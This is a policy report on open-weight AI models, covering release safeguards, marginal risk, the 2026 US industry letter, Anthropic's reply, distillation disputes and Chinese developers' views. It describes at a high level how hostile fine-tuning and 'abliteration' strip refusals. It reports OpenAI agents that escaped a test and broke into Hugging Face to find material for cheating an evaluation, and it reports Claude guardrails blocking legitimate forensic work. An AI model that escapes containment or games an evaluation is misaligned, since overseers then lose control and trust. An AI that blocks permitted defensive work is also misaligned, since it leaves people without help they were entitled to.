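# How developers of open-weight AI models view safety and release policy

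## What it means to release a model's weights, and who does it

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, run it on their own machines and alter it, because its developer has published the *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. A *closed* model stays on servers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface (API). American companies keep most of their strongest models closed, while Chinese companies have mostly published theirs. Developers disagree, sometimes sharply, about when publishing weights is safe.

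A set of weights is a large file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model of that size takes a lot of specialised hardware, but people can rent it by the hour, and much smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

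### What the download allows, and which safeguards it removes

The user of a hosted service sends requests and gets answers. The developer controls everything else and can change the model, withdraw it or ban the user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what people gain from having the weights themselves. They can run the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. They can adapt it to a particular task and build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. Researchers can also do safety work that requires looking inside the model.

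Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models, used such models itself in 2026 to help investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. It turned to them after the guardrails on closed Claude models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

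The same freedom removes most *safeguards*, meaning measures against misuse. Some safeguards run on the developer's server and aren't part of the weights file, including filters that scan requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. A developer can publish filter software with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial for the user to disable. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. Moonshot can't monitor a copy of Kimi on somebody else's machine in the same way.

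Refusals, by contrast, are trained into the weights, so they stay with the model when someone downloads it. The evidence so far suggests that they offer little protection. Anyone with the weights can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the best current safety training. Some methods are designed to resist this, and the best of them lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even a model that resists thousands of steps may fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

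There is also a popular shortcut called "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search word "abliterated". (A search count includes many variants of the same few models, and it gives no idea of what people do with them.)

Closed models have weak refusals too, and users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts. But the developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak and patch it for everyone.

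### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later and that people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month. OpenAI could make that model harder to find by taking down the page, but it couldn't delete or repair the copies people had already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review coordinated by the UK government, notes that there is no way to make sure every existing copy receives a safety update.

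Because published weights cannot be recalled, a developer who releases them takes a risk on what other people will later get the model to do, as well as on what it can do now. Fine-tuning on a few examples, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised, and people will keep finding such techniques after the release. In a *staged release*, the developer postpones this risk by widening access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored service and only then to downloadable weights, and can change course at any point before the last step.

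Users also want permanence. AISI counts a dependable base among the benefits, and that base is dependable because the developer can't take it back.

### Marginal risk

People disagree about how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should keep the weights private, and much of the disagreement depends on what they compare the model with. The *absolute* risk of a release is all the harm that people could do with the model. The *marginal* risk is only the harm that the release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right measure for judging openness.

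OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that a model can look dangerous on its own even when its release adds little to what is already available. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on the hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting skill that matter for biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Those results alone would make a permanent public release alarming, but DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models that anyone could already download, performed about as well, so the release added little on this test.

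The argument's strength depends on which model is used for comparison. A closed model with the same score is a poor comparison, because an attacker has to get past monitoring and account bans to use it. Other open-weight models are a fairer comparison, but then every developer can point to the previous release. Several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, and no single developer is held responsible for the total. The argument also doesn't justify being the first to release a model at a new level of ability.

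### Open-weight is a lower bar than open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open-source". The stricter definition requires the developer to release the code and the information about training data that outsiders need to study, rebuild and modify the model, under a licence that lets them do so. OLMo meets this definition because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

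Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, although its developer, Moonshot, calls it open-source. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, but Lv lists no training data. Few releases are as complete as OLMo's.

Releasing the training data along with the weights hardly affects misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights. It does help scrutiny, because outsiders can search OLMo's training data for dangerous material but not K3's.

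### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published increasingly large versions over the following months and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Kimi K3 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights.

Meta did the most to make open weights normal. It gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights publicly within about a week. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with some restrictions on use. A table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows that Alibaba and the French start-up Mistral AI had published their own models by the end of September 2023. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories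 began by building on Llama.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 was capable and cheap enough to frighten investors, and the chip maker Nvidia lost more value in one day than any company had in the history of the US stock market. The release also gave independent safety researchers a model near the frontier whose internals they could study. In June 2025 the Chinese search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been a leading advocate of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

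Meta has since moved partly away from releasing weights. Epoch's table lists Muse Spark, Meta's April 2026 model, as available only through an API. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026.

### Who releases weights

The table gives the main developers, with a model family in brackets where one is well known.

| Type of developer | China | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
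| Large technology company | Alibaba (Qwen), Baidu (Ernie), Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance | Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (Phi) | |
| Start-up or other specialist AI company | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, StepFun | OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Mistral AI, France |
| Non-profit | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | |
| Public institution | | | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates (Falcon) |

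This report includes Google and OpenAI because they publish the weights of some models, but for most of the argument it treats them as *closed laboratories* because they keep the weights of their most capable models private. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have usually released the weights of their flagship models. They are also much smaller businesses. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), whereas Alibaba has a large cloud business to support its models.

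Chinese developers lead the field in open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In December 2025, on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open-weight model. Leaderboards can be gamed and downloads are only a rough guide to use, but these flaws probably don't explain so wide a lead.

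### How far behind closed models they are

Epoch AI put the general lag of open-weight models behind the leading models at four months on average between January and May 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks of different skills into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because they had to come out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required a strictly higher central score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

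The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

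AISI measured only cyber capabilities, and estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. AISI describes one of these in detail, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier, so 4 to 7 months looks too short for V4-Pro on this kind of task. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

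AISI's cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, while Epoch's general gap had grown slightly from an average of three months over 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimates that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability, defenders have months to prepare using the best closed systems before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. The length of the next window is unclear. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

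### How to find out what developers think

The obvious method is to ask them. No published survey appears to have put questions about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, to a sample of open-weight developers. The nearest studies come at the matter from the side:

- *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveys people who have published at least one model on Hugging Face, together with programmers who reuse such models. Its questions concern trust, documentation, the tracing of a model's origins and governance.
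- *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) draws on 16 interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners, but these are people who build on models that others release.
- *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) examines 14 open language-model projects and finds motives such as wider access, open science and better coverage of neglected languages.
- *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collects the risks that developers name in the descriptions they post with their models on Hugging Face. Most are technical faults such as bugs and poor output. Malicious use comes up less often.

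The last of these is perhaps the most informative, but a developer may worry about misuse and see no reason to mention it on a product page.

The remaining evidence of developers' views is what they say, write, test and do. Public statements can be shaped by their audience and by the speaker's commercial interests. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a letter aimed at policymakers, who could restrict a business in which several of the signatories have a stake. Dario Amodei, who disputed part of their case within days, runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. No outside body enforces developers' written policies. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework had never promised one.

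Developers also choose which of their own tests to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from *adversarial fine-tuning* done before release. In this kind of test, testers train a model to misbehave to estimate the worst case. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, or may never have run them.

Independent testers have no product to protect, but they choose which models to examine, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, whose models CAISI evaluates. Release records and responses to laws show what developers do, which is harder to fake than opinion, but they are poor evidence of motive. A company that withholds its best model may be worried about misuse or may want to charge for access.

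## The public argument in the United States

Most of the American AI industry took a public position on open weights within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions against laboratories that stole American intellectual property. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 start-ups, wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The group argued that cutting off foreign models would weaken American start-ups and give the AI giants a monopoly. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, shared a second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),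 the subject of most of the later argument.

### What the signatories claim

The signatories first argue that open-weight models widen access, because a start-up, university or public body can build on one without training its own from scratch or paying a closed laboratory's prices for every routine task. They expect this to increase competition among cloud providers, chip makers and application companies as well as model developers. They also argue that customers gain control, because a company that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house and no supplier can lock it in. Hardly anyone in the dispute contests these economic arguments. Dario Amodei, the letter's most prominent critic, accepts them, with the qualification that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

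The safety arguments are more contentious. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and rehearse their response. They also think relying on a handful of closed models is dangerous because these become single points of failure. In their view, intruders can breach closed models, and the models can go wrong in ways that outsiders can't see. They expect openness to produce better safeguards because many researchers can examine the weights, find flaws and fix them, as programmers do with open-source software.

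A fault in a dominant closed model affects every customer at once, but its developer can also fix it for all of them at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can yet reliably find a dangerous skill in a model by inspecting its weights. People also have different incentives to install fixes. A bug in a web server hurts the people who run the server, so they install the fix. A model that is good at writing malware hurts other people, and somebody who downloaded it for that purpose has no reason to switch to a safer version.

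The letter's signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they don't say whether any model could be too capable to release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a demonstrated harm comes too late to prevent the release of the model that caused it, though it can still inform the rules for the next one.

They ask policymakers for shared datasets and evaluation tools, more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* notes that they mention neither Moonshot nor China. A company could therefore sign without taking a view on whether Americans should use Kimi K3, which probably helps explain why so many did.

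### Who signed, and what they sell

Reports give very different numbers of signatories because companies kept signing. Nvidia's copy from the day of publication carries 25 names. Later reports put the number above 70, and Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 at the start of August. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) puts it at more than 270 on 3 August. (The start-ups' letter of 22 July, with 200-odd signatories of its own, is a separate document.)

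Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter on the first day. OpenAI had backed it by 26 July, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). By August, Google, Amazon and SpaceX had also signed. Anthropic had not, nor had the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes OLMo, or any of the main Chinese developers.

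Most of the signatories have money at stake. Meta, Mistral and Arcee AI publish weights themselves. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell sell hardware for running downloaded models, and Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent it out. These companies benefit when many people run models, almost regardless of who trained them. Microsoft both publishes the small Phi models and owns one of the largest clouds. Software companies such as Box, Replit and Perplexity build products on other people's models and want those models to be cheap. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the list shouldn't count as 270 independent judgments about safety, and few of these companies have any special knowledge of biological weapons.

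OpenAI and Google are the unexpected signatories, because both keep their best models closed and would gain customers if the government restricted open ones. But signing required little of them. The letter contains requests for policymakers but none for companies to publish anything, and both companies already release smaller open-weight models.

OpenAI has changed its public position on openness more than once. It promised openness when it began in 2015, then kept its main models closed for years. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter wasn't its highest priority. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August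 2025.

On the day of the 2026 letter, Altman wrote that he was "glad to see this" and wanted the United States to win with both open-weight and proprietary models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he had taken no part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese models. But La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators. OpenAI could raise those concerns and sign the letter without contradicting itself, since a company can support American open-weight models while wanting Chinese ones to face obstacles.

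### Anthropic's reply

Amodei responded on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, after some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the most capable candidate, but not the only one. Open weights are irrelevant to this worry, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

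His secondary worries are that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will behave in ways their developers never intended. He argues that open-weight models may be riskier than closed models in these respects because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about these risks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

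Amodei wants the government to do three things instead:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. He argues from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers spend more computing power on training them. China makes few advanced chips of its own, so without American ones it can't build more powerful models than the United States.
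- Crack down on *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, where companies do it on an industrial scale. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls.
- Require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed and from any country, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

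All three would also help Anthropic commercially to some degree, although its own models would have to take the tests. The distillation measure would protect Claude most directly.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the proposed tests. The developer of a closed model can add filters or restrict access and try again. Those measures can't be enforced once people download the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model may have to change the model itself or keep the weights private. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous for a related reason. Amodei supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, mandatory testing could block the strongest open releases even without a law banning all open weights.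 Amodei would presumably reply that this depends on the test results, and he points to research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open weights safer.

The administration did not adopt the idea at first. In early August, officials told AI developers that they would not put open-weight models through the government's voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026).

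Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but he reads it as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in each case. "Necessarily" is his word, and the claims the companies signed are weaker. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if attackers gain more. But their conclusion depends on something close to the stronger claims, because a gain for defenders is a poor reason to release the weights if attackers gain more.

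### The dispute over distillation

A company can distil a closed model without its weights by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Developers also routinely distil their own large, expensive models into smaller, cheaper ones.

*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek earlier in 2026 of distilling its models. In July, senior administration officials said they had evidence that Moonshot had covertly trained on American rivals' models, according to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*. Moonshot denied it. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because the best evidence is in the closed laboratory's account records and the accused company's training data, which neither side has much reason to disclose.

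The two camps are closer on policy than their public quarrel suggests. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the unlawful extraction of value from closed models. Amodei says he wants these too. They still disagree about where lawful learning ends, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has taken the most permissive view. He wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", and says the United States can't lead if it restricts itself here. Meta has an interest in that rule, because a company that is behind has more to learn from its rivals' outputs than they have to learn from its own. La Nación reports that Meta's best model, Muse Spark, doesn't perform as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

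Amodei also claims that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is consistent with his claim. But skilled Chinese engineers could equally well have achieved the same result without distillation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about how they came this close.

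The dispute matters for open weights because many of the accused companies publish theirs. Whatever they learn from Claude can then end up in models that anyone can download for free, without Claude's filters and account bans. Amodei, however, says the open weights are "far less relevant" than the backing of an authoritarian state.

### Whether openness helps people build safeguards

Non-profit developers make the best case that open weights help safety research. EleutherAI, a research group that volunteers started in 2020 to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, signed the letter and has long argued that independent researchers can't study how language models work if only a few companies hold the weights. Such research needs snapshots of a model from successive points in training, and EleutherAI published many for each of its Pythia models so that others could watch an ability or a bias develop. Ai2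 goes further and argues that scientists also need the training data and code.

A researcher who can only send prompts to a closed model can't trace a refusal through the model's internal layers or retrain the model to see how easily it stops refusing. Much of what outsiders know about the weakness of safety training comes from people who did these things with open-weight models.

The argument doesn't require every model to be public, however. Most of this work can use models somewhat behind the frontier, and a laboratory could give vetted researchers access to the weights of a more capable one. The non-profits can reply that the company would then be choosing its own critics. That objection is a good reason for an outside body to do the vetting, but it doesn't justify letting everyone download the most capable models.

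Openness makes it easier to discover that a model's safeguards are weak, but researchers still have no lasting way to stop people from removing its refusals. On present evidence, Amodei is therefore right that openness doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to build, at least for the open-weight models themselves.

### Whether access helps defenders against cyberattack

Nearly everyone cites the same example, Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. According to the company's own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system and ran code on one of its machines. The attacking agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend.

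The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's team wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, which meant feeding a model large numbers of real attack commands. Claude's guardrails blocked this. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's later account, names the models as Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

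This is good evidence for the fairly narrow claim that a capable model defenders control can be useful in an emergency, when they have no time to argue with a provider about a blocked request. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the Internet Storm Center at SANS, a security training institute, draws the same lesson and tells defenders to plan their tools before an emergency.

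The case doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers. The attacking models were OpenAI's own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and according to OpenAI they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Because these were closed models that had got out of a test, the case isn't evidence of what criminals do with open weights. It does give some support to the signatories' separate claim that relying on closed models isn't inherently safe.

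People have also overstated the example. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face as a company that used open models "to patch vulnerabilities". In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis but lists fixing the flaws separately, without mentioning the model. The company, which signed the letter and depends on open models for its business, adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed laboratory could fix part of the problem by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them. This would not provide the second benefit Hugging Face cited, keeping the data in-house.

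No systematic study appears to have measured whether wide access to capable models lowers or raises the damage from cyberattacks, so the rest of the case is theoretical. In his Meta essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, everyone would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. He adds that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and so will get more out of the same models.

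This claim has some merit in the long run, since software contains a finite number of flaws and a repaired flaw stays repaired. In the short run, however, a small hospital or a town council may take months to install an available fix, and an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Zuckerberg himself says the claim becomes "definitively true" only once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and he proposes that leading AI companies help the government harden critical systems in the meantime. He also wants them to give the government early access to partly trained models. That proposal works only because the laboratory withholds the model from everyone else while officials use it to find flaws, so it resembles a staged release more than immediate access for all.

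### Whether access helps defenders against biological attack

The signatories don't mention biology. Their argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks, and it doesn't apply easily to biology because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei gives the example of a sufficiently capable model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried the first Covid-19 vaccines into use. Giving every vaccine researcher the same model might speed up vaccine design, but it would help much less with trials, manufacturing and the delivery of billions of doses.

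Zuckerberg's answer relies mostly on history. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He also expects that giving people scientific tools will reduce the risk in the long term, and he asks for humility because there are so few precedents.

The historical record of bioterrorism is reassuring only to a limited extent. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median death toll of the attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person in a way that would let an attack grow. But the median is a weak measure of a risk that lies almost entirely in rare, very large events. These attackers also worked without capable AI, and probably failed partly because they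 lacked skill. If a model can supply that skill, the record is a poor guide to future attacks.

The same essay gives another reason for patience, which is that AI will make an attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly. On this view, a small disaster should come first, and governments will then overreact and ban open weights, so campaigning for restrictions beforehand wastes political effort. The essay acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before AI makes a much deadlier one possible. A ban after the warning would also not affect models that people had already downloaded, including any powerful enough to have prompted the ban.

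The case for access is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity, where it has a plausible mechanism and one well-documented example, than in biology, where no one in this debate has described a defence that works as fast as the attack. Amodei wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer such questions. Testing can show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but not how well hospitals and vaccine makers would respond.

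### How Meta's position changed

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could scrutinise them, and that large institutions with more computing power could restrain small groups of bad actors. He also wrote that openness suited Meta because, unlike the closed laboratories, it didn't rely on selling access to models for its income.

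A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then built Muse Spark as a closed model. La Nación reports that this change came after Meta had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the company began selling access to Muse Spark in July 2026. Safety may have been part of the reason for the change, but by then the commercial reason Zuckerberg had given for openness no longer fully applied.

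His tone changed again that summer. On 28 July 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that the government should not ban Chinese models, and on 10 August he announced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta will resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), but Muse Spark remains closed.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of the balance of power. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. He therefore wants to spread the technology widely, so that people and institutions check one another. For example, he says a superintelligent lawyer would corrupt the courts if only one person had it but improve them if everyone did.

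The essay's argument for open weights has a gap. Much of the essay concerns a personal agent that Meta will offer to billions of people in free and paid versions. A hosted service can give everyone an AI lawyer without Meta publishing any weights, but Meta would then control everyone's lawyer. If concentrated power is the danger, the argument applies to Muse Spark as much as to Claude.

Zuckerberg and Amodei agree about chips. Jewish World Review quotes Zuckerberg as saying that export controls have slowed foreign laboratories. They disagree about testing. According to TechCentral.ie, Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation between laboratories and the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", and warns that a delay of even one month could add significant risk to American leadership. He would leave more of the decision about releasing models to the company, and Meta plans to let its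 independent directors approve the safety criteria for release.

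## What Chinese developers say about openness and risk

None of the main Chinese developers signed the American letter of July 2026. Their executives have explained their views mostly to Chinese audiences, in interviews, at conferences and, in DeepSeek's case, at a private meeting with investors whose transcript leaked. For years they talked about talent, customers and scientific ambition, but said very little about what people might do with a dangerous model. In the second half of 2026, some of them began to discuss cyber and biological risks and to attach conditions to releasing weights.

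### Reputation, hiring and pride

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, gave the fullest explanation for openness in a July 2024 interview, half a year before R1 made the company famous. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published a translation in *Deepseek*. Asked what would protect DeepSeek from competitors if it gave its inventions away, Liang replied that keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was a team that had learned how to innovate together.

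He added that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it. Engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work, so publishing also makes a company more attractive to join. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". DeepSeek was then hiring mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, who probably benefit a lot from a public record of their work because they are not yet well known.

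Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at other Chinese laboratories also see open release as a way to gain credibility in the international AI community. Once several laboratories had published strong models under permissive licences, the others came under pressure to do the same.

Reputation is a good reason to publish something, but a company can also earn respect by publishing papers and slightly older models, so it doesn't have to publish its most capable weights as soon as they are ready.

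Liang also gave a national reason, saying that China had hardly taken part in real innovation during thirty years of information technology and should become a contributor "instead of freeriding". The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. "We will not change to closed source," Liang said. He thought it more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

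Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that Chinese laboratories were releasing open models "to make ourselves feel good" while the gap with the United States might be widening. Most American models are closed, he said, so comparing open models makes the Chinese ones look better. He was speaking at AGI-Next, an AI summit in Beijing. An abridged transcript is in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

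### Outside help

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same summit that his team had come to open source partly by chance. In 2023 it had a small model with 1.8 billion weights, which it used only for experiments because it didn't have the computing power to run all of them on the 7-billion-weight version. A junior colleague suggested publishing the small model. Lin thought it was almost unusable and couldn't see why anyone would want it. The colleague answered that many master's and doctoral students didn't have the computing power for the larger model either, and could finally graduate on time with the small one. Phone manufacturers later asked for a model between the two sizes, and the team made one.

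Lin also described how users find faults. People who tried Qwen's image-editing model noticed that when it removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which ruins precise retouching. His team would never have thought of this problem. They fixed it in a later version. Tang told a similar story about Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Users complained that it couldn't program a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, and Z.ai responded by training on many realistic programming tasks.

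Both improvements were possible without publishing weights, since customers of a hosted service also complain. But publishing weights lets outsiders make new versions of a model. Qwen has about 180,000 such versions, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, which summarises a discussion on Chinese state television. In that discussion, Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud said that open source brings developers and companies into a shared ecosystem.

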